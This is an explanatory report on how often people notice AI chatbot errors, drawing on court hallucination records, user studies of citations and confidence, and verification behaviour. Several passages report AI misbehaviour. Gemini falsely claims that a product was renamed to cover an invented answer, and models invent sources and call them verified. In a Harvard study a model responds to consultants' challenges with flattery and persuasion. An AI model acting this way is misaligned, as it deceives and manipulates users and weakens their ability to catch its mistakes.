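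The value of e depends on the kind of error. A user can spot an invented case in a minute by looking up the citation, but may not learn of a case the model missed unless someone repeats the research. Users who check only that sources exist can therefore overestimate how much models have improved. On HALLUHARD's research questions, search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reference failures by 77% but its failed claims overall by only 30%. A user who checked only the references would have caught 37% of the failed claims without search and 12% with it.

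Some users don't check for errors because they don't realize a model wrote what they are reading. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. According to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

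### Users who hardly ever see an error

One contributor to the Straight Dope thread had used Claude and Copilot for hundreds of hours, hardly ever saw a mistake, and couldn't understand why other people kept complaining. They then asked Google's Gemini how to subscribe without linking the service to their personal account. Gemini recommended a cheap business account with a $20 add-on called "Gemini for Business" and listed its usage limits. The user bought the account and found no such add-on. The real one cost $24 and required a more expensive account. Gemini responded that Google had changed the names a few days earlier, but the user checked and found that this was false.

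The contributor blames the way Google tuned Gemini to please people. That may be part of the reason, but the questions also differed. This user had talked to Claude about philosophy and *Star Trek*, where there are few exact facts to check. Subscription prices are exact and change often, and customers see the real price when they pay. So the Gemini question was easier to get wrong, and the error was easier to notice, whichever model answered.

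Good evidence supports users who say errors are rare. If they ask about well-documented subjects and use a strong reasoning model with search, a very large majority of the claims they read will be true. At GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate in everyday use, someone who checked every detail would find a major error in about one answer in 17, and OpenAI's newer models have done better in the company's own tests.

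Users who rarely notice errors can also argue that critics call too many kinds of mistakes hallucinations. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online and thinks the word has become nearly worthless because people use it for any mistake. In Caulfield's example, Google's AI search sometimes presented a false story about a photograph as true because it accurately summarized web pages that repeated the story. He recommends asking a follow-up question, such as what evidence there is for and against the claim. A user who does this may treat the first answer as a draft and remember only the corrected version, while a user who stops after the first answer will remember an error.

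Asking the model for evidence against its first answer works only if the user sees a reason to doubt that answer, because otherwise they won't ask.

### Specialists who meet errors daily

Specialists already know the easy answers in their field, so they tend to ask about obscure or unsettled points, where models do worst. They also recognize more of the errors they get. If 30% of the answers are wrong, a specialist who asks five questions a day gets 1.5 wrong answers a day on average. With a 70% chance of noticing each one, they notice about one a day.

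In *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump*, the essayist Freddie deBoer described getting GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent sources in August 2025. He asked for quotations or citations on very specific questions. The models invented sources, apologized when he objected, and then invented more, which they described as verified. He was trying to induce errors, so his experiments show that this kind of question could easily produce them, but not how often other users encountered them. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

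DeBoer's argument about the effort of checking is harder to dismiss. He points out that if users have to verify everything, as defenders of chatbots often say they should, they lose much of the reason for using one. A software engineer who commented on the post goes further, saying that in most professional work, checking a model's output takes longer than doing the job. Whether it does depends on the task. Checking a list of 20 article titles is quicker than compiling one, but checking that no important article is missing may require a new search.

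The same commenter compares trust in chatbots to "Gell-Mann amnesia", in which people notice errors in a newspaper's coverage of their own field but then trust its coverage of other subjects. One person can notice a chatbot's errors often in one subject and rarely in another. Suppose a lawyer asks 100 questions about law and 100 about gardening, and 10% of the answers are wrong in each subject. If she has a 70% chance of noticing each legal error and a 10% chance of noticing each gardening error, she will notice, on average, seven legal errors and one gardening error. She might conclude that the chatbot is worse at law, although its error rate is the same in both subjects.

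Posts like these are personal accounts, and neither side's posts come from a representative group of users. People are more likely to write about a ridiculous error than about correct answers, and the Straight Dope thread was a request for cautionary tales.

A survey could reach a more representative group, but many surveys measure only how many people use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites surveys of this kind for the legal profession. In one, by Law360 Pulse, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That shows how many of them could encounter an error, but not how many noticed one.

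Even a survey that asked how often people notice errors would measure only the error rate multiplied by the chance of noticing an error. If scientists reported twice as many errors as the public for the same number of questions, they might be getting worse answers or checking more of them. To find out which, researchers could ask respondents to save a random sample of their conversations, have experts check them, and compare the errors the experts found with those the respondents remembered.

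### Errors that an opponent can check in minutes

Court records are more reliable than forum posts because judges examine the documents and give reasons. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known list of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. As exceptions, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to track every fake citation.

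Most decisions on the list involve fabricated material. Of the 50 latest as of early May 2026, 42 involved a fabrication, and 40 of those involved at least one fabricated case. Fifteen involved a misrepresentation of a real case, and all but one of those also involved a fabrication or a false quotation.

The result was nearly the opposite on HALLUHARD's research questions. When GPT-5.2 Thinking used search, about seven of its failed claims cited a real source that didn't fully support them for every one that had a bad reference. Some of the difference may arise because people wrote their court filings with models that lacked search, which invent more sources. Invented sources are also more likely than other errors to reach a judge.

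Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes, and they can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist. To show that a brief misstates a real case, they have to read the judgment and persuade the court that the brief's interpretation is wrong rather than merely optimistic. Lawyers stretched precedents long before chatbots existed, so a judge who sees a misstatement may not suspect AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes plain fakes, such as invented cases and quotations, from "trickier" inaccuracies about real cases.

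Some kinds of error are probably much more likely to be noticed than others, which distorts the record. Suppose that a set of briefs contains 10 invented cases and 90 misstatements of real ones, and that courts describe 80% of the inventions but only 5% of the misstatements in their decisions. The decisions will then include 8 inventions and 4 or 5 misstatements, so nearly two thirds of the recorded errors will be inventions, although inventions were only a tenth of the errors in the briefs. A relevant case that a brief leaves out is even less likely to appear in a decision, since the brief contains no false statement for the court to describe.

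A judge can miss even fabricated cases. In *Payne v. State*, one of the 50 decisions, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on the hallucinated material, which included two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones.

### State Farm's counsel

In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight of their filings in a Los Angeles lawsuit contained seven citations to cases that didn't exist. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026), the lawyer who had used the AI tool, a legal platform called Irys, mistakenly thought that it was connected to the legal database Westlaw and that it checked citations.

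The homeowner's lawyers found the errors and raised them in court. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that a review by State Farm's side also found wrong case names and quotations that didn't appear in the cited decisions. A Los Angeles judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A sanction of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California.

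Both sides had the same filings, but only one had a reason to doubt the citations. A lawyer who mistakenly believes that software has already checked the citations is less likely to check them herself, and so less likely to notice the tool's errors. Other lawyers have given simpler explanations. One in South Carolina, quoted in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology".

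Irys does offer a feature called Cite Check. According to Brinsa, it is separate from the research tool and checks whether a case exists, is cited accurately and is still good law. Irys warns users that passing the check doesn't mean a case supports the argument, according to the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. The check should have caught the seven invented cases, but it might have passed a real case with an invented quotation.

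### Leiske v. Kidd

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, a lawyer corrected an AI error in a way that made it harder to notice. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, set out what happened in an order of July 1:

- On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs filed a brief.
- On January 27 the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated statements of law.
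- On January 28 the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used AI to revise the text and that nobody had verified the citations before filing. He filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around erroneous statements of law but kept the statements.
- The defendants then listed the misrepresentations that remained.
- On January 29 the plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

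The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people, such as company directors, who must act in others' interests) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organization they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about the use of company money for personal benefit, but Will found that it doesn't contain that principle.

With the quotation marks in place, anyone could have searched the judgment for the quoted words and found them missing. After the lawyer removed the quotation marks, a reader had to study the judgment to learn that it didn't support the sentence.

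The defendants still found the problem within days, which shows that a motivated opponent can catch misstatements as well as inventions. Users rarely have such an opponent outside court. A tenant whose letter to a landlord relies on a misread statute may never learn of the mistake if the landlord doesn't know the law either.

Knowing a tool's weaknesses makes a user more likely to notice errors only if the user acts on that knowledge. The lawyer who signed the brief was well informed about AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. But he had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* also records.

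### Why court counts are not error rates

Nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI, so the error rate can't be calculated. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded Charlotin's list on October 12, 2026, and counted 568 US entries from 2025 and 2026 that involved lawyers. Those entries would be about 0.6% of AI-assisted filings if US lawyers filed 100,000 such documents in that period, or about 0.06% if they filed a million. Both figures would leave out documents with errors that nobody caught or that lawyers corrected before filing.

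The list has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions on the list | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| July 3, 2025 | 168 | Willison |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). From July to December 2025, the list grew by about three decisions a day. In 2026 it has grown by about five a day, and the pace was roughly the same in the first four months as in the next five.

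More lawyers now use AI models, so the growing number of errors in the list doesn't mean that the models have become less accurate. Brinsa describes a Stanford study which estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) with signs of AI assistance in Santa Clara County, California, rose roughly sevenfold, from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Over the same years, US entries involving lawyers rose 26-fold, from 14 to 361, with more than two months of 2026 still to come. One county may not be typical, but the comparison suggests that wider use explains only part of the growth. The list may also have become more complete, because opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases, and several entries credit other people with finding the decision.

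The count is still far from complete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (March 2025) said such counts include only a small share of the actual cases. The 11 opinions came from a Westlaw search, but most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear there.

The records also can't show which users make the most errors. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases on Charlotin's list in which lawyers had submitted the filings, with orders dated from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Another 160 US cases involved people who represented themselves.

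In a Hacker News thread on *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a user named cortesoft objected that these shares mean little unless we know how many briefs small firms file. If firms with up to 25 lawyers file 90% of all briefs, their briefs are no more likely than those of larger firms to appear on the list. If they file 45%, their briefs are about 11 times as likely to appear. Even then, small firms might not get more errors from AI. Large firms have more staff to check citations, so they may catch more errors before filing.

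The same problem arises when comparing tools. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named a tool, and 18 of those 34 involved ChatGPT. Vaquill found a similar share a year later, with ChatGPT or a GPT model in about 57 of the 117 US lawyer entries that named a tool. ChatGPT could lead both counts because more lawyers use it. Roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries named a product sold to lawyers, so the errors aren't confined to general chatbots.

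Britain's figures depend heavily on who is counting and what they include. Barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of false citations in UK cases had 76 entries on September 3 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and had reached 100 by October 28 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. By his provisional classification, 64% of entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers acting for others. He notes that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often.

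A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau looked only at published judgments from England and Wales, while Lee covers the whole UK and includes earlier years. But the Bureau also counted undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, so a case can be on its list even if the AI got no facts wrong. In one case, a police officer had asked Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the most tear-jerking victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice.

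## Do citations, length and confident wording make errors harder to notice?

Citations, long explanations and confident wording tend to make people trust an answer more, even when it is wrong. Good sources can help people reject wrong answers, but most people don't open the sources. In experiments, people with no special knowledge of a subject could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

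### Citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 paid participants ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. For some participants, the citations linked to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and for others, to pages found for somebody else's question.

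Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase of about 0.4 points is small, roughly a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, citations add 0.39 points and making them random subtracts 0.27, for a net increase of 0.13. With about 870 ratings in the random group and 1,064 in the group without citations, the margin of error on that difference is at least 0.2 points.

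It is also unclear why participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Participants could see where a citation led only by holding the mouse over it, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For those checks alone to lower average trust by 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have needed to fall by nearly 3 points, but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55. Much of the gap may come from chance differences between the groups.

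A larger study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with Ding's main result. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes from people who typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with search, and chose the one they preferred. They then estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation ahead in either kind of citation would win about 57% of otherwise even contests.

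We would expect this result if voters counted citations without opening them, since an irrelevant link looks the same as a relevant one. But it is a correlation, and answers with more irrelevant citations may also make more claims, which voters may like for other reasons. The citations were also classified by a model judge, and only for about 800 conversations.

Unlike those two studies, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted false answers. The researchers asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering each one, participants saw an answer from an imaginary AI model called Theta, which was wrong half of the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with links to three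 sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What Theta's answer included | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Would ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.9 | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.4 | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.6 | 26% |

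Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when neither came with an explanation or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 10 percentage points. Chatbots with search usually give both sources and an explanation. With both, participants accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with neither, and were more confident in the result.

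The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment shows the effect of good citations. In deep-research reports, many citations don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may give readers of such reports a false sense of trust, but they tested models, not readers. None of the 18 user studies reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) had people read a deep-research report either.

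Suppose a report has 200 citations and 21% of them don't support their claims, the rate Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found in the GPT-5 reports they studied. A reader who opens five links at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one bad citation, so a small sample is a good way to judge the report as a whole. But the reader will find only about one of the 42 bad citations on average, and has a 2.5% chance of checking any particular one.

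### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer's accuracy from its text. They showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams or short trivia.

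The score for these judgments is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50%. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations left most of it out.

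In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanation separately. It began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or missing. Participants' ratings followed the wording closely. The ratings also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help participants separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Participants scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none.

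These models are old, and the researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models. Newer models are right more often, but people may still be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. A better model may also write a more convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

People also prefer longer answers outside the laboratory. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analyzed, length had a coefficient of 0.33, larger than the coefficient for the number of citations. For simple factual questions, the coefficient for length was only 0.16. Voters may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer when they ask for analysis or advice. But a developer who trains a model on such votes will reward length and citations whether or not they make the answer more accurate.

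An explanation can also stop people from asking follow-up questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 65% of participants who saw a wrong answer without an explanation said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw a wrong answer with one. People are therefore least likely to follow Caulfield's advice to ask a chatbot for the evidence against its answer when the wrong answer looks complete.

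Questioning a model's answer doesn't always help. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a Harvard study found that when Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged what they thought were mistakes, the model responded with persuasion techniques such as flattery. It used these techniques more as the consultants kept objecting.

### How often people open the sources

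The best data on everyday behavior come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew record their browsing. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

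The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicking, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others. More than half of searches with ten or more words produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches with one or two words. Many searches are trivial, and some users may have checked the answer another way, so the 1% doesn't mean that people should have checked the other 99%.

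Participants in experiments open links more often. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The screen included links and a Google search panel. The table compares their control group with the other studies.

| Study | Setting | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
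| Pew Research Center | People's own Google searches | Opening a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Paid participants, their own questions | Holding the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Paid participants, set questions | Opening a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Paid participants, medical questions | Opening a link | About 56% of questions |
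| Kim and colleagues, preliminary study | 16 people describing their thoughts aloud | Opening a source | 63.8% |

People varied widely around the averages. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

Surveys give mixed evidence on how many users check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Many said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verify AI content.

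People can truthfully say they check citations even if they rarely do. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, although they checked fewer than 10% of the answers. A survey question about whether people check citations measures something closer to the 42% figure, but their chance of noticing an error depends on how many answers they check.

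Opening a source also doesn't guarantee that the reader will notice the error. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the sources were good. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24% of the time. Participants opened sources about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong.

### Do professionals catch more?

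One objection to these experiments is that the participants had little at stake. Someone paid about $12 an hour to answer trivia questions has less reason to open a link than a doctor treating a patient or a lawyer representing a client.

The objection is partly right. The 16 people who described their thoughts to a researcher opened sources more than twice as often as the online participants, perhaps because somebody was watching. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers left AI output unchecked mainly because nobody paid attention to the errors. But the comparison with Google users counts against the objection. People searching for their own purposes opened links much less often than paid participants did, though their questions were often easier.

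Studies of doctors test this more directly. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

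All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. This follows from the other figures, though it sounds worse. If a doctor has a 30% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all four is below 1%.

Experience partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing what they thought were an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories on a rating scale, without a chatbot's fluent text, so people can defer to a machine even when it offers no persuasive explanation.

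*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who made less accurate diagnoses with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI.

These were all simulations, so no mistake could have harmed a patient. Real consequences might have made the doctors more careful, but the lawyers who filed invented cases faced real consequences and were still careless. Researchers also risk their reputations when they cite a paper, yet in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copy reference entries without checking them. Among reviewers of papers, 23 of 30 said they don't check references thoroughly. But only 13 of the 75 AI users said they cite papers that AI suggested without reading them. The samples are small, and people may understate bad habits.

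Professionals can catch most errors in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who was at the appointment, or who has the recording, knows what the note should say, but a doctor approving a reply about an unfamiliar medical question, or a lawyer reading an AI summary of an unfamiliar case, has to look up the correct information. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

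### Do people check less when errors are rarer?

If a chatbot is usually right, most checks find nothing, and people may stop making them. This can be a sensible choice. Let r be the share of answers that are wrong, e the chance that a check exposes an error, L the time lost to an error that nobody catches and c the time a check takes. Checking saves time on average only if

r × e × L > c

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 70% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes 3 hours. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 4% of answers are wrong. If a new model lowers the error rate from 10% to 2%, a user saves time by no longer checking. For a lawyer who would lose 100 hours to an invented case, the threshold is about 0.1%, so checking is still worthwhile with the new model.

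If users stop checking answers because a model has become more accurate, whether they miss more errors than before depends on how careful they used to be. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. A user who catches 35% of the errors misses 6.5 per 100 answers, and a user who catches 90% misses 1. If the error rate falls to 2% and both stop checking, each misses 2, which is fewer than before for the first user but more for the second. In general, a person who stops checking misses more errors only if the error rate has fallen by a smaller proportion than the share of errors they used to catch. The danger is therefore greatest for careful professionals.

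Axios raises the possibility that people might stop checking AI if it becomes accurate enough, but the evidence so far is indirect. The study of radiologists fits the idea. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. But no comparison group saw errors from the start, so nobody can tell how much the early run of correct suggestions contributed.

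Ding and colleagues expected participants to check less as they went through their ten questions, but found no decline. But the median session lasted 17 minutes, which may be too short for a habit to change. Even when errors are frequent, people don't always check. Theta was wrong half of the time, and most participants still never opened a source. In the *GhostCite* survey, 31 of 75 researchers who use AI said they meet hallucinated citations often or very often, yet most reviewers had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

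A proper test would randomly assign people to chatbots with different error rates for several weeks, then plant the same errors in every chatbot's answers and count how many each group caught.

Users may also check less because checking takes longer. *Legal Hallucination* compared eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that newer ones gave more citations per document, from a wider range of less familiar cases that are harder to verify. Newer models didn't steadily invent fewer cases, and GPT-5.1 invented them significantly more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. If a brief has twice as many citations and each takes twice as long to check, checking them all takes four times as long. The extra work seems to discourage checking, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder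 to verify.

### What helped in trials

General warnings are the easiest remedy to add, but they have the weakest evidence behind them. In one trial reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no measurable effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

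More specific warnings worked better. In another study in the review, describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. A legal research tool, for example, could carry a warning that it sometimes presents one side's argument as the court's decision. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising but the evidence for it limited.

Stating uncertainty helps people judge answers if the wording matches the model's actual chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording was doubtful for answers likely to be wrong and confident for answers likely to be right. Participants' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Someone who learns that option B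 is doubtful still doesn't know whether A, C or D is correct. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Stating uncertainty is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with a control group that saw none:

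- A single score for the whole answer had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or checked its answer.
- Red shading on individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.
- A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning reduced link-opening from about 56% to 32% of questions, and web searches from 34% to 25%.

None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The diagram may have seemed so thorough that participants felt no need to check. The diagram's exact effect is uncertain because the paper also gives link-opening rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones in that group, which can't average to 32%. The scores were also unreliable because models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

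Visible contradictions seem to help more. Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison includes only three such questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

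Sources had the clearest benefit, which Blanchard and colleagues attribute to their making claims easier to check. Quoting the relevant passage beside each claim should make checking easier still, because the reader wouldn't have to open a page and search it. The quotation would have to be copied directly from the page, since a model that writes it from memory can invent it.

Designers also face a trade-off between preventing errors and helping people accept correct answers. In the experiment with Theta, sources alone led to the fewest accepted errors, but adding an explanation led people to accept more right answers. If a is the share of the model's answers that are right, and people behave as they did in the experiment, the two designs produce equally many right answers when

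0.734a + 0.318(1 − a) = 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

which gives a ≈ 57%. With any more accurate model, people would get more answers right overall with the explanation, but they would also accept a larger share of the model's errors.
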